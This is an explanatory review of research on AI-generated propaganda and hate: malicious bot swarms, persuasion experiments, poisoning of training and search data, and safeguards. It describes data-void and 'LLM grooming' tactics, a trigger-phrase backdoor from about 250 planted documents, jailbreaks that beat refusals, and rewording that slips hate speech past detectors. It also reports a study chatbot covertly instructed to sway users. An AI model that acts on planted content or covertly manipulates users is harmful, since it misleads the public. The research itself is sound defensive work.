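Anthropic analyzed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterms. About 0.51% of them involved elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations.

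### What a swarm would add

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue for greater concern in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. The accounts adapt to replies as they come in, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts posted the same text on a fixed schedule, which made them fairly easy to spot.

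The article's first author considers "synthetic consensus" the greatest danger. In *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026), a University of British Columbia press release, he calls it "the illusion that 'everyone agrees,' engineered at scale". People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. If the same view appears in a gardening group, a parents' forum and a football thread, a reader may take the posts as independent judgements when one operator is behind them all.

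This addresses the argument about demand, because a swarm would join conversations that people are already having and would not have to attract readers as a propaganda site does.

Schroeder and colleagues separate what has happened from what they expect, and they call their accounts of how harm could occur "conditional claims". Some of their main claims have much more evidence behind them than others.

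| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Propagandists can publish more without losing credibility | Observed | The study of DC Weekly |
| Readers often take generated falsehoods for human writing | Observed in experiments | The DisElect study by Williams and colleagues |
| Campaigns have used deepfakes | Observed | The 2024 elections in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States |
| Thousands of AI personas will coordinate and adapt with little supervision | Predicted | Advances in AI agents |
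| Fake consensus will shift opinion across communities | Predicted | People's tendency to follow their peers |
| Coordinated abuse will drive its targets out of public life | Predicted | No study cited |

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), a paper on African countries, similarly concludes that the components of a swarm, such as memory, planning and consistent personas, are already emerging, but that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. The closest example of such a swarm in OpenAI's case reports is the Rybar batch of six differently worded tweets, but people apparently ran that operation.

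CopyCop has already moved into smaller languages such as Swahili, but it is unknown whether readers believed any of its content. Both sides' evidence is weakest for the countries where cheap translation matters most, which the sceptics' studies hardly cover.

Both sides can also cite Russia's Internet Research Agency as support. A study of its 2016 Twitter operation found that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues see this as an example of the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. But a shortage of posts doesn't explain why so few people saw most of them. More posts from the same accounts might only have reached the same 1% more often. To have more influence, a swarm would have to win trust outside that group, which nobody has yet observed.

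Researchers also dispute the effect of repetition. In experiments, people are more likely to believe a claim they have encountered before. Simon and Altay reply that this effect disappears when people distrust the source. When Donald Trump repeated false statements, for example, belief in them rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats. But those people knew who was speaking, so the studies don't test a swarm's main advantage, which would be hiding that its many voices have one source.

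### What one article can do to a reader

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on whether generated propaganda persuades people, using a survey of 8,221 American adults from December 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers took six real articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating its main point and three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate, and had it write three new versions.

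Participants rated claims such as "Saudi Arabia committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall". Of those who had read nothing on the subject, 24.4% agreed, compared with 47.4% of those who had read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who had read GPT-3's version. Two of the 18 generated articles failed to make the intended point. Without them, agreement among GPT-3's readers rose to 45.6%, and the difference from the human propaganda was no longer statistically significant.

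The study's most striking figure, 52.7%, suggests that GPT-3's articles were more persuasive than the human propaganda, but it comes from a comparison that favours the model. The researchers improved GPT-3's instructions and counted only the most persuasive of its three articles on each topic, while they had only one human article per topic. They picked the best articles using the same survey answers that measured persuasion. A real propagandist would have to guess which version worked best or pay to test it.

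These opinions were also easy to change. In Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024), Goldstein said that people may know little about such foreign-policy questions, and that generated propaganda might have less effect on which candidate they choose in a two-party election.

### Conversations persuade more than articles

Later experiments have mostly tested chatbots that argue with people, and some involved candidates. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. The American trial had more than 2,000 participants. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, about six minutes of chat moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, more than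 a typical campaign video does. One of the researchers gave Scientific American a lower figure of "a couple of percentage points" and called it "not a huge effect". Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British participants and covered 707 political issues. It compared talking to a model with reading a 200-word message the same model had written. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. The reported differences imply that the message moved opinion by about seven points on a 100-point scale and the conversation by about ten. The seven-point figure is the relevant one for most web pages, because readers can't converse with them. A month later, about two fifths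 of the conversation's effect remained.

Many people fear arguments tailored to the individual, but tailoring added less than half a point to persuasion on average. Filling the conversation with facts, or claims that looked like facts, worked much better, but it also made the models less truthful. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

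When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to invent information, it did not become more persuasive. But falsehood does not seem to make a model less persuasive either. In further experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were wrong. This weakens one of the sceptics' reassurances, that chatbots persuade people mainly because they offer sound evidence.

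The 2026 experiments compared AI with human experts, including 56 elite competitive debaters who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The AI changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since received coaching. The AI's advantage would probably be much smaller in a comment thread, where a typical post is a sentence or two long.

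The effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later.

A propagandist may not need a leading company's model to get these results. In the 2025 study, researchers made a small Llama model, which can run on a personal computer, as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one most likely to change the person's mind. However, the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, so the whole system cost more than the small model alone.

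### Why a survey result does not transfer to the web

In a persuasion experiment, the researchers make sure that everyone in the treatment group sees the message. On the web, the average effect on a population depends on two quantities:

average effect = share of people who see the message × effect on those who see it

The Rybar tweets show how much the number of people reached matters. If seeing a tweet had the same effect as reading a GPT-3 article in the 2021 survey, the least popular of the six, with 57 views, would have persuaded 11 people, and the most popular, with 150,000 views, almost 29,000. The true numbers are surely much lower, because scrolling past a tweet is very different from reading an article for a survey. Many machine-written pages are on domains that few others link to, so they may persuade few people however well they are written.

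The people who open a page are also self-selected. Someone who follows a link to a story claiming Zelensky owns yachts may already dislike him, so the story has less room to change their opinion.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested how hard it is to get people's attention. They ran an ad on Meta's platforms offering a dollar to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

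They nevertheless estimated that chatbots could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign ads. That comparison assumes that a chatbot would keep all of its survey effect in real life, while an ad would keep only 1%, the lowest estimate from any of their 12 experts. The median estimate was 14%, which would bring the cost of ads down to about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

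The best test so far of persuasion in ordinary use is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks over eight weeks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' opinions on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Other users had an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

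Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, more than ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion would have shifted it by about one point, which could be due to chance.

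Lack of exposure explains only part of this gap. Four in ten targeted users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt it. Among those who heard the chatbot's case because of the hidden instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068, still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Brief arguments seem to persuade people far less than sustained ones.

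Velez and colleagues tested how a chatbot company could influence its own users, which differs from a swarm of strangers posting on a forum. In some ways, persuasion was easier for their chatbot than it would be for a propagandist, because they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week with it and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views. But the chatbot was a single voice, so it could not fake a consensus. They note that even a very small effect could matter in a close election.

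### Abuse does not have to persuade anyone

A woman who receives a thousand threats is worse off even if nobody else reads them and nobody's opinion changes. Low demand for such messages does not protect her, because the sender chooses who receives them. Simon, Altay and Mercier make a similar point about sexual deepfakes, which harm the women in them even if they never reach a large audience.

Generated abuse is as cheap as generated propaganda, although the sender still needs accounts that the platform doesn't remove.

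Schroeder and colleagues predict that swarms will target politicians, journalists and dissidents with abuse that adapts to their replies and looks spontaneous. By the time a platform realizes that one operator is responsible, the target may already have withdrawn from public life. If that happened often, fewer critics would speak up, which would also harm people who had never been threatened. The prediction is plausible, but the article contains no measurements of how often abuse has this effect or whether AI makes it worse.

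The public cases don't settle the question. Samantha Ettus, the influencer in the ABC News report, loses time to blocking accounts whether a person or a program writes the messages. Some people might find abuse easier to ignore if they knew that a program had written it, while others might be more frightened by the volume. Experiments that ask for opinions before and after a chat cannot measure these reactions, and researchers could not ethically send threats to volunteers. They could instead follow people who already receive abuse and record whether those people post less or leave a platform as the volume rises.

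The effect on bystanders is just as uncertain. Anna Rogers compared GPT-4chan's posts to passive smoking, which implies a harm that builds up slowly and that a single survey would miss. Testing this would require following readers for months and comparing them with people who saw fewer such posts.

### Whether fakes make people doubt the truth

Even fakes that nobody believes might do damage by making people doubt things that are true. Simon and Altay describe a small German experiment that gives this idea some support. People who watched a deepfake rated all types of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them it was fake. But each person saw one short clip, and the researchers did not check whether the distrust lasted.

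People can distrust AI-generated information in general and still be influenced by it. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* tested a misleading AI-written article in two experiments with a total of 1,223 participants. A warning beforehand lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Correcting the specific claims afterwards did reduce that influence. The article influenced participants whether they thought a person or an AI had written it, so labelling such text may not help much either.

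People already seem too suspicious of news, so making them more suspicious may not help. An analysis Altay co-wrote, covering studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, found that people are generally good at telling true news from false, but that they doubt true stories more often than they believe false ones. For someone who reads mostly reliable news, becoming more sceptical of everything would mean rejecting many true reports to catch a few false ones.

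Simon and Altay see little evidence that generative AI has caused widespread doubt so far. They think people may respond by relying more on outlets they already know, and worry that exaggerated warnings about AI and elections could reduce trust in democracy. Schroeder and colleagues are more pessimistic. They suggest that some propagandists may welcome exposure, because news of a fake campaign can spread as much confusion as the campaign.

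Politicians can also exploit the doubt by dismissing genuine evidence as AI-generated, a tactic that researchers call the liar's dividend. There is limited evidence that this works. It is less clear that AI makes it more effective, since politicians denied authentic recordings long before chatbots existed, and whether people believe a denial depends largely on how much they already trust the politician.

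## How hateful and false pages get back into AI systems

A page that nobody opens can still reach people through a chatbot, either because a developer trained the model on it or because the chatbot found it in a web search while composing an answer. In training, the page is one of billions, and whatever the model learns from it stays until the company retrains or replaces the model. A page found through search is one of a handful of results, and it stops affecting answers once it no longer appears among them.

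### What happens to a page before training

According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), developers generally train on a filtered version of Common Crawl because the raw version contains many duplicates, adult pages and forums full of hate speech.

The filtering differs between companies, but the usual steps would treat a hateful post and a fluent false article very differently.

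| Step | One-line hateful post | Fluent false article |
|---|---|---|
| Language filter keeps text in the wanted languages | May fail if it is mostly slang | Passes |
| Quality filter drops short, repetitive or badly formed pages | Fails alone, but may pass inside a long thread | Passes |
| Duplicate removal deletes near-identical pages | Removes copied posts | Removes copies, but may miss a rewritten version |
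| Toxicity filter looks for banned words or abusive language | Probably fails, unless the hate is in code | Passes |
| Blocklist excludes named sites | Fails if the forum is listed | Fails if the site is listed |

None of these steps checks facts, so the false article gets through unless someone has already listed its site. Chatbots also make it easier to evade duplicate removal. DC Weekly's word-for-word copies would have been easy to remove, but its reworded articles probably would not.

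Developers may also choose to remove only some duplicates. The developers of FineWeb, an open collection of filtered Common Crawl text, removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stays online can enter the training data repeatedly. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb. Removing duplicates across crawls would have left 58 million.

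A filter also can't restore missing reliable text. Among state media pages in the English crawls, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump came mainly from editorially independent outlets blocking crawlers, while the number of pages from controlled outlets changed much less. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, down from 0.36%. Their share is far higher in small languages, at 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. About three fifths of the state media pages in those two languages came from controlled outlets.

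A few developers specifically filter out propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for European languages, describes filtering Russian text by topic. It argues that Russian pages on certain subjects mostly repeat the state's view because the law suppresses the alternatives. Filtering by topic presumably also removes some honest writing, but it doesn't require anyone to check millions of articles.

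### Training on 4chan

Removing hateful text before training seems a sensible precaution. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) linked toxic web text to models' tendency to produce abuse that nobody requested. Further training on other text made such abuse less common, but prompts could still trigger it, and the researchers questioned whether a model can ever fully "forget" toxic text.

However, a model trained on filtered text is worse at recognising abuse because it has seen little of it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether some toxic text might help. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, adding posts from 4chan's /pol/ board in steps from 0% to 25% of the data. The posts came from the archive that Kilcher had used for GPT-4chan.

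They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. One was a plain instruction to be respectful. Another was preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others. A third was steering, which pushes the model's internal activity in the opposite direction to the one that corresponds to toxicity as the model writes. The scores below show, from 0 to 100, how toxic the models' continuations of a set of test passages were.

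| Treatment | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic when left alone and less toxic after every treatment. The researchers' explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has separate directions for, so concepts share them. They measure the sharing, which they call entanglement, as the largest overlap between one concept's direction and any other's:

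entanglement of concept i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

Each v is a direction of length one, so the result is 0 when a concept has its own direction and 1 when its direction coincides with another concept's. In a toy model, a concept with few training examples was highly entangled, and became less so with more examples. If the same holds for toxicity, steering a model away from it also disturbs unrelated concepts when the model was trained on little abusive text.

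The benefit of steering peaked at about 10% and then shrank. Strong steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but weak steering had little effect on this. Without steering, the automated jailbreak from July 2023 worked on both models at least 80% of the time. With strong steering, it worked 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the other.

This result comes from one very small model, and I wouldn't take it as evidence that hate on the web is good for chatbots. It depends on a developer applying the treatment afterwards, and anyone who downloads the untreated model gets the 49.5. A clearly separated toxic direction might also be as easy to turn up as to turn down. The finding may not extend to falsehood, which has no distinctive wording for a model to learn.

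### One-sided text in training

The best evidence that published propaganda changes models through training concerns Chinese state media. People wrote most of that material, and much of it may be slanted rather than false, so the evidence applies only indirectly to text from jailbroken chatbots.

Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open training collection, for documents that shared five-word sequences with media scripted or curated by the Chinese state (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, *Nature*, 2026). They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24% in some cases. The overall percentage therefore understates the state's share of the available text on a political question.

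They then trained an existing model, Llama 2, further on this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. But the documents were concentrated in a separate round of training after the main one. The same 6,400 scattered among billions of pages would probably have had much less effect.

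Commercial chatbots' answers are consistent with training on state media. Nine annotators compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3% of comparisons. This doesn't prove the cause, since the companies don't publish their training data. But when given the first half of a distinctive state media phrase, the models completed it 3% to 10% of the time, so their training data evidently included some of the material. Messing, one of the researchers, later found that newer models complete such phrases substantially more often.

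### Model collapse

Models may also deteriorate by learning from each other's output, whether or not it is hateful or false. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The text got worse with each generation. They called this model collapse and found that rare material disappears first.

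Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a training set has 100 pages, one of which is about a rare dialect, and a model learns the proportions perfectly. It then writes 100 new pages, each with a 1% chance of being about the dialect. The chance that none of them is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If that happens, the next model has nothing to learn the dialect from, and it can't come back. The chance that the dialect has vanished is about 53% after two generations, 73% after five and 84% after ten. In this example, bad luck in sampling is enough to erase the dialect, even though no model made a mistake.

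The main reply is that developers can keep the human pages. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models did not keep deteriorating when they added each generation's text to the original data instead of replacing it. In the example, 100 human pages and 100 machine-written ones would still include at least one page about the dialect. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found much milder damage when they kept a tenth of the original data.

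Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argued in *Strong Model Collapse* that this may not be enough. In a simplified mathematical setting, even a small fixed share of synthetic data could stop a model from improving as its training set grew.

The web in 2026 looks more like the mixed case than the closed loop. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of pages contain machine-written or machine-edited text. Developers can also keep their older crawls, and people discard some bad output before publishing. Models have become much more capable even as the machine-written share has grown. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) still warns that collapse might follow if that share reached 90%. Outright collapse now seems unlikely, but it is still unclear whether machine-written text is slowly reducing variety or making progress more expensive.

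Model collapse would not make a model more hateful, because hateful pages are also rare and would be lost in the same way as other rare text. It is more likely to harm chatbots' answers in small languages and on obscure subjects, where they already have little reliable text to draw on.

### The Pravda network

A chatbot that searches the web can use a page published the same morning without being trained on it. The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to exploit this. It is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. VIGINUM traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

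NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) counts 150 sites in the network, aimed at 49 countries. It cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, that the network publishes 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.6 million a year. Few people read them. One of the network's English sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and its Telegram channels averaged 43 followers.

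The American Sunlight Project concluded that the Pravda network's intended audience was probably software, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). Dougan, CopyCop's operator, had described a similar aim in Moscow in January 2025, saying that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan doesn't run the Pravda network, so his remark shows only his own aim.

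Hateful and false content can also reach AI systems indirectly through Wikipedia, which developers use for training and chatbots search. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly used Pravda articles as sources. Readers who distrust an unknown news site may well trust a Wikipedia article that relies on it.

### A third or a twentieth

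In its 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways. An "innocent" question was neutral, a "leading" one assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" one tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for bypassing its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

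A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*) reported a much lower figure. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, repeating each in several sessions in Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

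The choice of questions explains much of the gap. A third of NewsGuard's questions were malign requests to write a lie, and a chatbot's compliance doesn't show that Russian websites have influenced it. Some false answers came from other kinds of question. When NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact, although he had not banned it. But if the chatbots had complied with all 150 malign requests and answered everything else correctly, the rate would still have been 33.33%, almost exactly the published figure. An average over the three kinds of question is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see.

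NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim but urged caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. NewsGuard tested more chatbots, too. Only 56 of NewsGuard's 450 answers, or 12%, linked to the network's false stories. Many of the repeated claims may therefore have reached the chatbots some other way.

The lower figure also has weaknesses. The 416 answers came from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times, and Gemini gave two thirds of the answers that supported a false claim. With a different 13 questions, the figure could easily have been 2% or 15%.

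A third audit, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), compared chatbots' answers to neutral, biased and malicious questions about the war in Ukraine. The investigation, for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, tested four chatbots in five languages. They cited Russian state-attributed sources 11% of the time for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. An audit that asked only malicious questions would therefore have reported more than twice the rate of one that asked only neutral questions, with the same chatbots and subjects. Only two links in the investigation led to the Pravda network.

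### Data voids

All 34 Pravda citations that Alyukov and colleagues found were in answers to narrow questions about details the mainstream press had not covered. Questions about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers attributed the citations to data voids, where a chatbot finds little except unreliable pages, and found little evidence of grooming. They argue that if the network were targeting these voids, it would concentrate on obscure stories, but it copies almost everything.

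Lawfare, by contrast, describes both deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots and cases in which a laundered story just turns up in search results. Riddle, a journal on Russian affairs, finds no real contradiction between the Harvard review's findings and NewsGuard's. I think that is right, because a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day on every subject will fill some data voids without trying to, and the person who gets the false answer is misinformed either way.

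Hateful groups were using data voids before chatbots existed. In one case, white nationalists wrote pages around a phrase about crimes by Black people against white people, so that anyone who searched for the phrase would find those pages. That material influenced the man who murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested how little text it takes to get planted material into chatbots' answers. They found or created 56 data voids, published a single page for each, and put related questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page turned up in 31% of the answers, and in 42.3% when it was on a site that search engines could find fairly easily. Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited the planted material included any warning about it. Asking sceptical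 questions helped only slightly.

The experiment began with somebody already asking about the planted subject. A real propagandist would first have to make people curious about it, which takes an audience. The 31% counts every answer in which the page appeared, including a few that only listed the link, so it isn't a rate of deception. But search results show the reader a short list of odd websites, whereas a chatbot turns the same pages into a confidently worded paragraph.

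### The newest audits

In NewsGuard's general test of false news claims, which goes beyond the Pravda network, chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points to changes companies made during that year, when they had their chatbots decline fewer questions and let them search the web. A chatbot that stops declining questions will give more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The rate was just over 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The claims change between audits, so the fall may be partly due to chance.

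The most useful recent test is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), carried out with NewsGuard in July, because it left out malign requests and compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. The journalists asked six chatbots 30 neutral or leading questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did.

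The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, while Microsoft Bing's failed on most of them. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. Some did, but one of Meta AI's answers repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and included doubts about it only in the sixth paragraph.

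| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | 45, a third of them malign | Repeats the false claim, even with a caveat | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13, mostly on obscure details | Confirms the false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, 2025 | 15 in five languages, a third malicious | Cites a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
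| NewsGuard, January 2026 | On 10 false claims in the news | Repeats the false claim | Over 28% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 30, none malign | Fails to debunk the claim clearly | About 25% |

### Where a little text goes furthest

A small amount of text matters most in search, where one page can supply most of an answer on a neglected subject. It makes up much less of a large training dataset. If the Pravda network's 3.6 million articles a year averaged 500 tokens each, they would total 1.8 billion tokens. The English part of the FineWeb training dataset has more than 15 trillion, so a year's articles would equal about 0.012% of it, even if all of them were in English and passed every filter.

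A small number of sources can sometimes influence training too, when other relevant text is scarce. In Uyghur or Belarusian, a few state outlets already supply a noticeable share of the text available for training. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 planted documents could teach models of several sizes to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared. No other text in the training data used that phrase, so nothing counteracted the planted documents. Changing what a model says about a subject that millions of other pages discuss would presumably take far more documents.

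When few sources cover a topic, accurate pages can also have more influence. Morgan Wack, who led the study of DC Weekly, told NPR that chatbots give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers have found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once the articles enter its training data.

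## What limits the flow between the model and the reader

Fact-checks improve a chatbot's answers only after someone has published a false page and a crawler has copied it. Companies, platforms and governments can also act earlier: when a model produces the text, when somebody posts it, when a label could show readers its origin, and when a search engine ranks it. Most model and labelling controls don't work on uncensored models, so limiting their output falls mainly to platforms and search engines.

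### Refusals, filters and bans

A company that hosts its own chatbot can fix a weakness for every user at once. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) asked six models for statements about 34 groups of people, such as Christians, refugees and gay people. It sent the requests both plainly and with two jailbreaks from earlier research. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the same jailbreaks, again sending each model 1,836 requests.

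GPT-4 gave 321 hateful answers in the first test and none in the second. GPT-3.5's count fell from 1,079 to 455 because only one of the jailbreaks still worked on it. Vicuna and Baichuan2, open-weight models that the second team ran in the same versions as the first, still gave about 870 each. Mistral-7B, which was not in the first test, gave 1,253.

The second team had a language model label the answers. On 900 answers that people had also labelled, the model mistook harmless text for hate three times as often as it missed hate, so its finding of no hateful answers from GPT-4 is believable. But two old jailbreaks are an easy test, and the result is little evidence about newer ones. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS also gave no hateful answers, though only in the form OpenAI released.

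Companies can add a classifier that checks each answer before the user sees it, so a jailbreak has to get past both the model and the classifier. Anthropic reported in 2025 that such classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks on one of its models from 86% to 4.4%. Those classifiers screened for help with chemical weapons and similar dangers, which are easier to define than hate. A classifier for disinformation would also have to distinguish false claims from true ones.

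Account bans block users rather than individual texts. OpenAI bans the operators it reports on, but nobody has published how many return under another name or switch to another model. CopyCop switched models, though a ban may or may not have been the reason.

Refusals, classifiers and bans require a company that runs the model and wants to restrict it, so they don't limit uncensored models or permissive chatbots whose operators choose not to use these safeguards. They also miss many plain requests because the text looks harmless.

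### Refusals that survive retraining

Some researchers have tried to make the refusals in open-weight models hard to remove. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) trained models against simulated attempts to retrain the safeguards away, and reported that the safeguards then withstood hundreds of steps of further training. Qi and colleagues (2024) tested this method and another, and found that modest changes to the attack could defeat both. They warned that such defences are easy to overestimate, because a safeguard that resists one attack may fail against a slightly different one.

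Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better for specialised knowledge. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that when models were trained without text about biological threats, it was much harder to add expert knowledge of the subject through later training. The method is poorly suited to hate speech, because a racist post needs no rare information and a model that can write an angry letter of complaint already has most of the necessary skill.

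Even a perfect method would protect only future models. People have already downloaded the current ones.

### Detecting hate, whoever wrote it

A platform can remove a hateful post without knowing whether a model wrote it, so moderation can in principle catch the output of all four production routes. Large platforms find such posts with automatic detectors, which developers have mostly trained on human writing. Shen and colleagues therefore tested eight detectors on their models' answers. After discarding refusals, they had 7,838 texts, including 3,641 that human annotators had labelled as hateful.

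They scored the detectors with F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really were hateful) and recall (the share of hateful texts that the detector flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated it for hateful and harmless texts separately and averaged the two. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | All machine-written text | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human posts |
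|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI's Moderation | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| Meta's LFTW | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Google's Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |

All eight detectors did better on the machine-written text than on human posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, and the pattern held in the replication. The machine-written hate may have been more explicit, since the requests named a group and often asked for something negative. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that such text evades moderators because it is unfamiliar.

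Shen and colleagues also concluded that detectors get worse as models get newer. Their evidence comes mainly from comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, and TweetHate's score hardly changed between the two. Much of the other detectors' decline came from false alarms. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless answers, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, and Perspective classified only 46% of GPT-4's harmless answers correctly. Becker and colleagues couldn't check whether the decline continued with OpenAI's later models, because those models produced nothing hateful to test the detectors on. Both teams found that automatically rewording hate speech got most of it past the detectors.

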